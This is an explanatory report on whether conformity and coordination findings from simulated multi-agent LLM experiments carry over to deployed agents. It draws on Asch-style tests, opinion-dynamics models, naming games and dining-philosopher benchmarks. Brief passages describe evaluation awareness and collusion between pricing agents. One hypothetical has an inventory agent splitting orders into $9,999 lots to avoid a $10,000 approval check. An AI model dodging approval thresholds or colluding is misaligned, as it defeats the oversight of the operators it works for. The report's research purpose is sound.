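# Do Simulated Multi-Agent Experiments Predict How Deployed AI Agents Behave? Testing Whether Conformity and Coordination Findings Carry Over

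## What these experiments are and what it means for a result to carry over

A simulated multi-agent experiment is a study in which several AI agents interact in an artificial setting whose outcomes affect nobody outside it. Researchers using such experiments to study how language models behave in groups have reported that the agents follow majorities, settle on shared conventions, collude when they should compete, and sometimes fail to work together at all. Companies are now using groups of agents for real tasks. Whether the findings hold for those groups is a question of external validity, which is the degree to which a result holds for agents, settings and conditions other than those studied.

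*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment. The researchers gave each of fifty copies of one language model a starting opinion. They then repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it the opinions of the other forty-nine and asked which side it supported. When the copies started evenly split, the group reliably moved to one side. When forty-five of the fifty started on the opposite side, the group nearly always stayed there. The effect disappeared with a second pair of opinions, and also with a second model.

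Suppose a company is about to run fifty agents that check supplier invoices. Each agent marks an invoice as fit to pay or as suspect, and each can see the others' marks. If forty-five of them mark a fraudulent invoice as fit to pay, will the other five do the same? The experiment gives the company a reason to ask this question but doesn't yet answer it, because the experiment has little in common with invoice checking beyond using fifty agents that can see each other's verdicts.

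### Agents, experiments and deployments

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text it receives is called the prompt, and its reply depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. An agent is a language model that is given a goal, and often tools and memory, and acts over several steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent more briefly as a model using tools in a loop. It runs a research product in which one agent plans an inquiry, then starts other agents that search for information in parallel.

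Engineers call the software around a model (its tools, message channels and store of past notes) its scaffolding. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that anyone who rewords an agent's prompt or adds a tool is in effect testing a different agent. A finding about "Gemma" or "Claude" is therefore always about that model in a particular scaffolding. The fifty copies in the opinion study had almost no scaffolding. They had no goal, tools or memory, and each turn consisted of one question and one answer, so they count as agents only under a loose definition.

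Deployment is the use of agents on real tasks, where their actions have consequences for people or property. The target setting is the deployment to which someone wants to apply an experimental result, in this case the invoice office. Such settings are becoming more common. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and says that much about their behaviour at scale remains uncertain.

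### Conformity and coordination

An agent conforms when it moves its answer or action closer to those of other agents because it has seen theirs. The psychologist Solomon Asch devised the standard test for conformity seventy years ago.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) described seating seven to nine students in a classroom and asking them to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the remaining student's turn. The 123 students tested this way answered wrongly on 36.8 per cent of those rounds. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reported that a control group of 37, who judged the lines without hearing anyone else, erred on 0.7 per cent. The error rate rose from 3.6 per cent with one opponent to 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent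 with three, and larger majorities added little. A single partner who answered correctly cut errors to about a quarter of what they were without one. Asch gave as much weight to the fact that most answers stayed correct and about one student in four never yielded.

The design works because the right answer is obvious. Nobody judging alone mistakes a three-inch line for one of four and a quarter inches, so an error made in a group is most likely due to the group. Researchers who adapt the test to language models still compare answers given alone with answers given in a group, but they change the setting. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) has a model choose a word to fill the gap in a sentence, first a hundred times alone and then a hundred times with a prompt listing other participants who all chose a word that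 the model had chosen less often. The paper measures conformity as the increase in that word's share of the model's choices, and all six frontier models tested showed an increase.

Those other participants are only lines of text, so such a test measures how one model responds to a reported majority and involves no group. De Marzo and colleagues fed the real answers of some copies to other copies, so each answer could influence later ones. The invoice company needs to know about both, because a weak influence on each agent may still add up to a large shift in the group, and a strong one may have no effect if the agents seldom start with the wrong answer.

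Coordination is broader than conformity. It means agents fitting their actions to one another's, whether or not the outcome is good for others. They can do this by copying one another or by dividing a job and doing different things. Reid and colleagues give an invented example of how coordination fails. A forecasting agent tells two colleagues that demand for retro games consoles is about to surge. The inventory agent orders a large amount of stock, assuming current prices, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250 per cent. Each agent does its own job sensibly, but the consoles sit in the warehouse. Coordination is collusion when it succeeds among agents who should compete and comes at the expense of others, as when two selling agents learn to hold a price high.

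### Internal, construct and external validity

A result can fail to support a conclusion in several ways, and the remedies differ. The usual vocabulary for describing these failures comes from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts it to trials of how AI affects its human users, but the definitions apply equally well to experiments on agents.

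Internal validity concerns whether what the experimenter varied caused the observed difference. If De Marzo and colleagues had always printed the majority's opinions at the top of the list, their agents might have been repeating whatever came first. They shuffled the list at every step and gave the agents fresh random names to rule that out.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Even Asch's own conformity score was imperfect in this respect. In interviews afterwards, some students explained that they had gone along in order "not to spoil your results". They were deferring to the experimenter, but the score counted them together with students who had concluded that the majority was right and they were wrong. Similarly, a language model that is given a list of opinions and asked to pick one may be yielding to the others, or it may be treating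 the list as a hint about what the person who wrote the prompt wants.

External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to settings other than the one tested. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If an agent plays this game greedily, it would take further testing to learn whether it is also greedy in a long negotiation over shared resources, with many parties and no table of payoffs.

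Papers use "internal validity" in different ways. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses it for whether a benchmark score reflects the capability it is meant to measure. The older scheme would call this construct validity, so readers of papers on agents should check which meaning applies.

An experiment can be strong in one kind of validity and weak in another, and improving one often weakens the other. Reducing a setting to a list and a question makes the cause easy to identify, but it also makes the setting less like any office where agents work. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) had three raters judge 19 studies of traits such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and none reached high external validity. Those studies looked for dangerous traits rather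 than group behaviour, so the result does not apply directly to research on conformity. But the reason Uuk and colleagues give, that artificial settings may not generalise to deployment, applies at least as well to the fifty-agent experiment.

### Predicting agents rather than people

Much of the published argument over simulations with language models is about whether the models behave like people, which is a different question from this report's. Social scientists would like to use the models as cheap substitutes for human subjects, and any claim about people made this way needs evidence that the models resemble them. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) separates this use from the study of AI behaviour in its own right, where a departure from human behaviour is as informative as a match.

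A simulation can be a poor guide to how people behave and still be a good guide to how deployed agents behave. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, object that language models act as an "average persona", giving answers that vary much less than those of a human population. This is a serious defect for a sociologist, but it may not be one for the invoice company. If the company deploys fifty copies of one model, the system it wants to predict also lacks human variety, and an experiment that added that variety would be a worse guide.

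Similarity to people is also not evidence that a result carries over to deployed agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports agents that matched the group outcomes of human players in social dilemmas but differed from them as individuals, and concludes that a model's fitness to stand in for people depends on the level at which one looks. That is a useful warning to anyone who simulates a population, but it doesn't help predict what happens in the invoice office. Even if the fifty agents had yielded in exactly 36.8 per cent of cases, as Asch's students did, the match would not show what they do with a forged delivery note. Testing whether a result carries over requires a comparison with agents at work.

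### How the laboratory differs from deployment

Roboticists have long called this difficulty the sim-to-real gap, where a controller works in simulation but fails on the physical machine. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents and sorts the possible mismatches under the four parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting in an environment. The parts are what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment changes in response, and what reward follows. The opinion study differs from invoice checking in all four. In the study, the agent observes a list, can write one of two phrases, changes one entry in the list by doing so, and receives no reward.

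That scheme mainly describes the environment. Settings can also differ in the agents and in who those agents interact with. The table lists both kinds of difference for the running example.

| | Opinion study by De Marzo and colleagues | Fifty invoice-checking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about being tested | A bare list and a request for an opinion | Real documents in a working system |
| Stakes | None, real or described | Money paid out or withheld |
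| Information | Every agent receives all the other opinions | Each agent has read papers that others have not |
| Goals | None given | Some agents must pay quickly, others must stop fraud |
| Mix of models | Copies of one model | Possibly several models, including a supplier's |
| Memory and duration | No memory; every answer starts afresh | Notes and past verdicts, kept over months |

Belief comes first because a subject who doubts that the situation is real can spoil every other comparison. Asch stopped the session and threw out the results whenever a student grew suspicious, since a student who knows that the others are acting no longer faces a real majority. The equivalent in AI is evaluation awareness, an agent's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested or is in a simulation. Experimenters can't watch an agent's face for suspicion, as Asch could with a student, so they have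 to find some other sign.

Real stakes are consequences outside the experiment, and they can differ from the stakes the agent treats as real. A prompt can describe the loss of a million dollars when no one loses any money, and the agent may or may not treat the description as true. Only what the agent treats as true when it chooses can affect its answer. A real loss can affect the agent only later, if at all, through what it observes next.

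Incomplete information means that agents do not know all the relevant facts, or one another's goals and knowledge. This affects whether conforming makes sense. An agent that has not read a contract is sensible to follow forty-five colleagues who have, but if it alone has found a forged delivery note, following them means ignoring the only evidence that mattered. Competing goals complicate things further, because they can produce behavior that could not arise in an experiment without goals. Reid and colleagues imagine an inventory agent whose orders are repeatedly delayed by a cash-flow agent. When the cash-flow agent demands approval for any order above $10,000, the inventory agent splits its purchases into lots of $9,999.

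The last two rows of the table concern which other agents are present and how long the system runs. *Emergence World* (2026) presents a continuously running simulation in which agents built on different vendors' models share one environment and keep lasting memories. The paper's rationale is that short, one-off tests cannot reveal what develops in such a setting. Real deployments also run continuously, often alongside agents that the operator does not control. An early mistake can then become a precedent that later agents look up, or another agent with a longer memory can catch it. Nobody knows in advance whether any of these differences will strengthen or weaken an effect, so the company cannot assume that laboratory results overstate it.

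Researchers deciding whether a finding will hold can work through these steps from least to most effort. The first is to state exactly what the experiment measured about conformity or coordination, because a vague finding cannot be tested. The second is to repeat the experiment with easy changes, such as rewording the prompt, swapping the model, and making the group larger or smaller. A result that disappears under these changes needs no further work. The third is to check whether the agents recognise that they are in an experiment. The fourth is to make harder changes to the setting by raising the stakes, hiding information and giving agents conflicting goals. The fifth is to compare the results with the behaviour of deployed agents, both on a public network where they already talk to one another and in trades of real goods and money. It is worth estimating the size of the effect in the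 target setting, and the uncertainty of that estimate, only after these steps are complete.

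## Stating what a conformity experiment measured

People usually summarize a conformity finding in a short sentence, such as "language models follow the majority". Before anyone can test whether that holds for agents in an invoice office, they have to restate what happened in the experiment. A particular model received a question, saw certain answers from others, and answered differently from how it would have otherwise. A usable statement of the finding names the model, the question, what the model saw, and the comparison used to establish how it would otherwise have answered.

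The comparison is the easiest part of a conformity experiment to leave out when describing it, but it differs between studies, so a conformity rate of 30 per cent can measure different things in two papers. Some researchers compare a model's answer in a group with its answer alone. Others compare its answers in two different groups, or ask the same question twice in one conversation and count the changes.

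### The opinion study as a curve

The fifty-agent experiment was one of a larger set in which De Marzo and colleagues ran nine language models on 100 pairs of opposed opinions. Most pairs were political or social, such as gun control against gun rights, and six were trivial, such as pizza against pasta. The procedure was the same each time. If an agent's reply matched neither opinion, the agent kept its old one.

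In the experiment, a single number, m, describes the state of a group. It is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting opinion B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. With 5 agents for A and 45 for B, m is (5 − 45)/50, or −0.8.

For each model and pair they then estimated P(m), the probability that an agent chooses A when the group stands at m. Nearly all the results fit one formula:

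P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so P(m) lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the number of agents supporting A. The shape of the curve depends on β and h. β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0 the agent ignores the group and picks at random, and as β grows, its choice depends more sharply on how the group is split. h is the model's own bias, positive towards A and negative towards B.

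With β = 2 and h = 0.2, for example, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A with a probability of 69 per cent. When 45 of the fifty agents support B, the probability falls to 8 per cent. The agent is equally likely to choose A or B at m = −0.2, when 20 agents support A and 30 support B. So h can be read as the size of the opposing majority needed to cancel the agent's preference.

Every prompt contained a list of other agents, and h comes from the answers to those prompts, so the experiment did not measure the view the model would give if asked alone. When De Marzo and colleagues varied the group from 20 agents to 500, h tended to shrink towards zero as the list grew, which would not happen if h reflected the model alone.

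### When a group stays stuck

The formula describes one agent's choice, and the behaviour of the group follows from it. If agents keep updating, the group settles where the share of agents holding A equals the probability of choosing A. The share is (1 + m)/2, and setting it equal to P(m) gives

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Physicists know this equation from the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the rest. If β is 1 or less, the equation has one solution, on the side the agents favour. If β is above 1 and h is small, there are two resting points, one of them on the side the agents don't favour. At that point, each agent sees a lopsided list, most likely gives the majority answer, and so keeps the list lopsided for the next agent. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, a group can rest at about m = −0.87, where about 47 of 50 agents support B, even though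 the same agents would have moved to A if they had started evenly split.

A stronger leaning eventually makes the wrong resting point disappear. At the moment it does, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] only just touches the straight line m, which means that their slopes are equal. The slope of the curve there is β(1 − m²) and the slope of the line is 1, so m has the size √(1 − 1/β). Putting this back into the equation gives the boundary:

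|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·arctanh√(1 − 1/β)

Here arctanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the boundary is about 0.27, so a pair with h = 0.2 can trap a group but a pair with h = 0.3 cannot. The equation leaves out chance. A real group of fifty could in principle escape through a run of unlikely answers, so physicists call the trapped state metastable rather than stable.

More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 per cent for the model labelled Gemini and about 30 per cent for the one labelled ChatGPT. To check the theory, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with almost all members on the wrong side. The boundary separated the pairs whose groups stayed there from those whose groups recovered.

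That check is good evidence that the equation describes these groups. The percentages are less general than they seem. They are shares of a list of pairs the researchers compiled, and a list with more one-sided questions would have produced lower percentages. The labels also don't identify the exact models. "Gemini" was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off, and "ChatGPT" was GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting. Both are small models, well behind the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested in October 2026.

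In the paper's title, "misalignment" means that a group holds the opposite position from the one it reaches after an even start. For example, fifty agents stuck on pasta would be misaligned if they would have chosen pizza after an even start. The experiment does not measure whether a misaligned group is also wrong by human standards, which depends on the pair of options.

De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could change a group's opinion, by adding agents that never changed their own and later removing them. For a pair inside the boundary, the group changed sides and stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. Even 225 stubborn agents among fifty ordinary ones had no lasting effect for a pair outside it. Some groups changed sides when the stubborn agents numbered less than a tenth of the ordinary ones. If invoice agents behaved this way, removing a faulty batch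 of them would not necessarily undo the damage.

### What the prompt left out

The prompt in the opinion study was a few lines long. It introduced a list of other AI agents and their opinions, and instructed the agent to reply with only the opinion it wanted to support, in square brackets. What the prompt left out matters as much as what it included for anyone applying the result.

Besides the stakes, the prompt left out the other agents' reasons, so the model had no argument to weigh and no fact to check. It had only the list and what it had learned in training. An invoice agent also has the invoice, which could by itself considerably weaken the other agents' influence.

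The prompt also did not show the agent its own current opinion, and the agent had no memory. Unlike Asch's students, who had to go against what they could see in order to conform, an agent in the opinion study had no earlier judgement to give up. Its "change of opinion" exists only in the researchers' record. The effect still counts as conformity because the agent's answers depended on those of the other agents, but it doesn't show how firmly an agent holds a verdict it has already reached.

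Most of the models had no opportunity to reason before answering. The settings turned reasoning off where possible and otherwise reduced it to the minimum, and the prompt forbade any text besides the opinion.

The summary of the study also omits that the printed prompt never states the two options separately, so an agent learns of them only through the list. When the list is split 45 to 5, both opinions appear, and the pull towards the larger side is a real preference for it. But once every listed agent agrees, the alternative no longer appears in the prompt, and an agent could choose it only by guessing its exact wording. This may partly explain why unanimous groups stay unanimous.

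### Tests with a right answer

Other researchers have stayed closer to Asch. They ask questions with a correct answer and first test how the model answers alone. An early example, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), kept the factual questions that a model answered correctly by itself and repeated them after up to nine invented participants had all given the same wrong answer. Models conformed more often on questions where they had been less confident. For Llama 3 8B, conformity was also more common in subjects where the model was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects. Any conformity rate therefore depends partly on how hard the questions were.

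Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced a larger test called BenchForm, with 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language. The model answers each question alone. It then gets the question again with the answers of six invented players, who in the basic version all choose the same wrong option. The conformity rate is

(questions right alone but wrong with the players) ÷ (questions right alone)

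In the basic version, the rate was 24.4 per cent for GPT-4o, 10.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B and about 95 per cent for the small Qwen2 7B. In another version, the players answered correctly for five rounds, which gave the model grounds to trust them, and then gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o's rate rose to 37.9 per cent.

This formula counts every new error, including errors that no player suggested and errors the model might have made if asked again alone. Llama 3.1 8B answered 53.0 per cent of the questions correctly alone and 52.5 per cent with six players urging a wrong answer, yet its conformity rate was 35.3 per cent. Its accuracy barely changed because it gained nearly as many right answers as it lost, but the formula counts only the losses.

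BenchForm's highest rates come from a version in which the players answer wrongly for five rounds and then correctly in the last. The average rate there was 47.2 per cent for the largest models of five families, against 23.5 per cent in the basic version. These rates are not evidence that models follow the majority, because the majority is right in the last round and a model that errs has moved away from it.

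Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, avoid both problems. They count a trial as conformity only if the model answered the question correctly alone and then adopted the wrong answer the majority gave. They tested twelve openly available models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, with seven scripted peers on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines. The average conformity rate was 13.3 per cent. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached 40.8 per cent, and none of the others exceeded 16.9 per cent.

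The study was mainly designed to vary who the peers were. The conformity rate rose to 16.4 per cent when the prompt put the model and all its peers in an arbitrary "Group Blue", and dropped to 4.2 per cent when the peers were in "Group Green" instead. Labelling participants as AI or human, or as members of the model's own family or a rival one, also raised conformity to the model's own kind, though the family effect was not statistically significant. Labels for whether participants had passed safety training or a safety audit had a larger effect. When the prompt did not mention the model's own standing, the rate was 19.6 per cent with peers described as having such a credential and 6.2 per cent with peers described as lacking it. The invoice company would have to record what its agents can see about one another, including names and job titles.

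Asch's finding that one correct peer reduces conformity did not carry over to these models. Without group labels, adding one peer who gave the right answer left the average conformity rate about the same, at 14.1 per cent. The largest models conformed slightly less, while several smaller ones conformed more and gave up the wrong answer only when its supporters were close to being outnumbered. When the majority shared the model's group label and the lone correct peer had the other label, the rate rose to 21.4 per cent, from 16.7 per cent with no correct peer.

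These twelve are not the strongest models available. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested frontier models with their fill-in-the-gap sentences, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the word the other participants chose. For words that the model already used some of the time, a single reported participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ten participants added 30 points for words that the model had never produced but that were close in meaning to its favourite, and nothing for words with a quite different meaning.

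One sentence in the study describes hikers motivated by stories of a certain kind of view from the summit. When alone, GPT-6 Sol always preferred "breathtaking" to "spectacular". After two participants had chosen "spectacular", it switched in 99 of 100 trials. It never chose "obstructed", however many participants did. "Breathtaking" and "spectacular" both fit the sentence, so switching did not make the answer less accurate. The large shifts in this study correspond to an invoice that a careful clerk could mark either way. A plainly forged invoice is more like the word with the wrong meaning, which the frontier models did not switch to, though ten sentences are limited evidence for a general rule.

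### The same model at 17 and at 95 per cent

Deployed agents often see their own earlier answers beside those of others. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested models in this situation in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. The model answers a question, reads the answers of six invented peers, and answers again with its first answer still in the conversation. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, four small models abandoned 62.9 per cent of their initially correct answers, compared with 15.6 per cent when the peers were divided. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5 per cent of their initial errors, compared with 32.7 per cent when the peers were divided.

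The paper's title states the conclusion the researchers draw from this difference, but the comparison is uneven. In the divided group, three of the six peers already give the right answer. A unanimous correct group therefore adds three votes for that answer, while a unanimous wrong group removes all three and puts all six peers behind a single error. The researchers also note that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, which limits how much its peers can help. The finding that wrong majorities do great damage in this set-up is secure, but the claim that they are stronger than correct majorities is less so.

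Models also change some answers just because they are asked twice. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models changed 25.3 per cent of their answers.

This study and the one on peer identity both tested Qwen2.5 7B. Qu and colleagues found that it gave up 95.5 per cent of its correct answers when the group unanimously gave a wrong one. Soffer and colleagues found a rate of at most 16.9 per cent. Both studies used a similar number of peers and multiple-choice questions, partly from the same collections. Asking the model twice cannot explain the gap, because it gave up only 4.1 per cent of its correct answers when its peers were divided. But one design showed the model its first answer and asked it to reconsider, while the other started afresh. The peers answered in short sentences in one study and with only a letter in the other, and the mix of questions differed. The two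 papers do not show which of these differences is responsible. A statement such as "Qwen2.5 7B conforms in 17 per cent of cases" is of little use unless it comes with these details of the experiment.

The percentage is a share of questions, because Soffer and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, a setting that removes the deliberate randomness from a model's replies. A given model shown a given prompt then either yields or does not. A rate of 13 per cent therefore does not imply that, in a company with fifty copies of that model, six or seven would yield on each invoice. Copies that see the same documents and the same verdicts will tend to yield together or hold out together.

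The single-agent tests bear on the trapped groups because a wrong consensus can last only if an agent that sees it joins it more often than not. If the model resists even a unanimous group on a question and gets another chance to answer, the consensus should dissolve, but if it yields, all fifty copies may stay wrong. A low average conformity rate is compatible with both outcomes, so the company most needs to know which kinds of invoice make the model yield.

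### Reasoning before answering

Most of these tests asked only for an answer, whereas many deployed agents write out some reasoning before they act. Soffer and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with an instruction to explain the reasoning first. The average rate fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, and from 7.1 to 2.6 per cent in models with at least 27 billion parameters. Most of the effects of group labels became too small to distinguish from chance.

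Qu and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning helped models resist a unanimous wrong group, reducing the share of correct answers lost from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent. But it made the models less willing to accept a correction when their peers were right. A likely reason is that the model's first chain of reasoning stayed in the conversation, where it supported the first answer whether or not that answer was correct. An office that wanted its agents to catch one another's mistakes would therefore gain less than the reduction in lost answers suggests.

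Asking a model to think again reduces conformity less reliably. When Weng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to re-examine its answer, its conformity rate after five rounds with trustworthy players fell from 37.9 to 11.0 per cent. The same request raised Qwen2 72B's rate from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent. The researchers also told the models to prioritise their independent judgement, so GPT-4o's improvement may be partly obedience to that instruction.

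A model can also reason in writing and still conform. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes an Asch-type test in which the model gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. In the replies that conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer. Naming the experiment made no difference to two Llama models. Any statement of a result should therefore include the wording that introduced the task, as well as the task itself.

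The value of β for a reasoning agent in the opinion study therefore remains unknown. The tests with right answers suggest that reasoning would weaken the pull of the majority, and a low enough β would free many of the trapped groups. But the model could work out the answers in those tests, whereas the choice between tea and coffee has no right answer. An agent that reasons about what to say there might well decide that the goal is to agree.

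### A record to copy

The table records one result from the opinion study in enough detail to compare it with a target setting. The entries come from the methods, the printed prompt and the list of model settings, since an abstract rarely contains these details. If a paper omits a detail, "not reported" is a better entry than a guess, because the missing detail may be the condition that matters.

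| What to record | Entry for this finding |
|---|---|
| Source | De Marzo and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Model and settings | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned, temperature 0.2; no tools |
| Question | Which opinion do you want to support? The pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", with no answer scored as correct |
| The other agents | 49 copies of the same model, whose replies were real and could change |
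| What the agent saw | Every other agent's current opinion, in random order under random names |
| What the agent did not see | Its own current opinion, earlier rounds, reasons, evidence, or any consequence of the answer |
| Form of the answer | One opinion in square brackets, with no reasoning |
| Comparison | Groups that started at 25 against 25 |
| What changed | The side on which the group ended |
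| Result | From an even start, groups consistently moved to "gender self-identification". From 45 against 5 in favour of the other opinion, virtually all of 25 runs ended on that other side |
| Where the effect was absent | The same model with "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels"; Llama 3.1 8B with the original pair |
| Not reported | The model's answer with no list; whether it took the prompt for a test |
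| Narrowest accurate claim | Copies of this model, asked for a bare opinion on this pair, keep up a nine-to-one majority against the side they reach from an even start |

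## Stating what a coordination experiment measured

A conformity result can describe just how one agent's answer changed. Coordination concerns how several agents' actions fit together, which depends on the task. For example, it is useful for two invoice agents to flag the same forged invoice, but if both pay the same genuine invoice, the company pays twice. The agents act alike in both cases, so reporting only that they acted alike doesn't show whether they coordinated.

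A usable record of a coordination experiment needs some details that a conformity test can do without. It needs the payoffs, meaning what each agent gains when their actions match or differ, and the channels through which agents learn about one another, including how often they can use them before acting. It also needs to state whether one agent's mistake spoils another's work and what the researchers counted as success.

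*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested agents on an old computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat, which computer scientists call a deadlock. When the agents moved simultaneously and could not talk, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 per cent of episodes and groups of GPT-5.2 in 25 per cent. Agents that made random legal moves deadlocked in 13.3 per cent. With one round of messages before each move, Gemini still deadlocked in 86.7 per cent of episodes, but with three rounds it never deadlocked in 20 episodes. The description "the agents could communicate" would fit both the one-round and three-round conditions, despite their different results.

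The choice of success measure can reverse a comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked about four times as often as the random agents, but its groups ate more, at 0.455 meals per time step against 0.303. Another study of the same puzzle, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), found that agents could earn a high reward in episodes where none of them ate.

### The naming game

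The best-known experiment on shared conventions among language models has simple payoffs. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether a group of agents would settle on one name for something with nobody in charge. Their standard group had 24 copies of one model, and the possible names were ten letters of the alphabet.

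At each step a program picks two agents at random. Each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent then learns what its partner chose. Each agent's memory starts empty and holds its last five interactions, including both agents' letters and the points. The program shuffles the list of letters every time, to rule out an effect of their order.

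The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds against a single "Player 2", and the agent has to say which letter Player 1 should pick. The partner keeps changing, so the agent reads the choices of several partners as the history of one. The prompt does not mention a group, and the rules do not reward agreement across the whole group.

If a partner will choose a certain letter with probability p, choosing that letter is worth on average

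100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

points. Against a partner that picks at random from ten letters, p is 0.1 and the agent can expect to lose 35 points. Once everybody uses the same letter, it gains 100. The best choice is always the letter the partner is most likely to pick, and neither player can profit from the other's loss. The result therefore can't show what happens when agents want different conventions, as when a supplier's agents and the company's agents each prefer their own invoice format. Even with these payoffs, some agents treated the partner as an opponent and accepted a loss in order to reduce the partner's score.

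Most early pairs failed to match. Then one letter became more common than the others, and eventually every agent used it. Groups of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached this point by the fifteenth population round, a unit of time that accounts for group size. Groups of the older Llama 2 70B took longer.

Some letters won far more often than others, and individual agents' preferences did not always explain why. Ashery and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, it chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, so testing one agent in that state would not have revealed the bias that emerged later. After a match it almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. By the third interaction M's share had risen to 56.3 per cent, because the model treated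 mirror-image histories differently. When it had played M against Q and then Q against M, it next chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Each extra choice of M made a successful match on M more likely, so the small difference grew until the group settled.

Ashery and colleagues also tried reworded prompts and random six-character strings in place of letters, in case the models had seen similar examples in training, and biased agreement still appeared.

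### How many committed agents it takes

In a further experiment, Ashery and colleagues started with a group that already agreed on one of two letters, by filling every agent's memory with successful matches on it. They then added agents that always chose the other letter. They counted the convention as changed once 95 per cent of recent interactions succeeded again.

The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, a majority, for Llama 2 70B. In every model, the letter that usually won from an even start was harder to dislodge. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

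An accurate statement of a tipping point has to name the model, the pair of letters and the letter the group started on, because these numbers don't establish a general one. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because the Llama 3 70B groups were twice the usual size and their agents remembered three interactions instead of five.

### When agents depend on one another's work

An agent in the naming game needs its partner to choose the same name, but never has to build on anything the partner made. Anthropic's August 2026 paper on multi-agent systems covers a task where agents barely depend on each other and one where they depend on each other heavily.

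In the first task, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. If one agent missed a flaw, the others could still find theirs. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the small chunks of text in which a model writes. Separate agents that worked alone on assigned directories found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The two groups differed in where they could look as well as whether they could talk, so coordination alone can't explain the gap. About half of the 266 flaws lay outside the assigned directories, and within those directories the two methods found roughly as many flaws per token.

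For the second task, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. To change the code, an agent opened a pull request (a proposed change), which took effect only when someone merged it into the main version.

Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests merged by the end, and how far agents worked on the same files. If w is the fraction of a file that an agent wrote, the rest of the file, 1 − w, is the work of others. An agent's code-sharing score is the average of 1 − w over its files, with each file weighted by w:

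code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) ÷ Σ w

An agent scores 0 if it wrote the whole of every file it touched, and 0.9 if it wrote a tenth of each of ten files. An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores about 0.13, so an agent doesn't look like a close collaborator just because it made a small edit to another agent's file.

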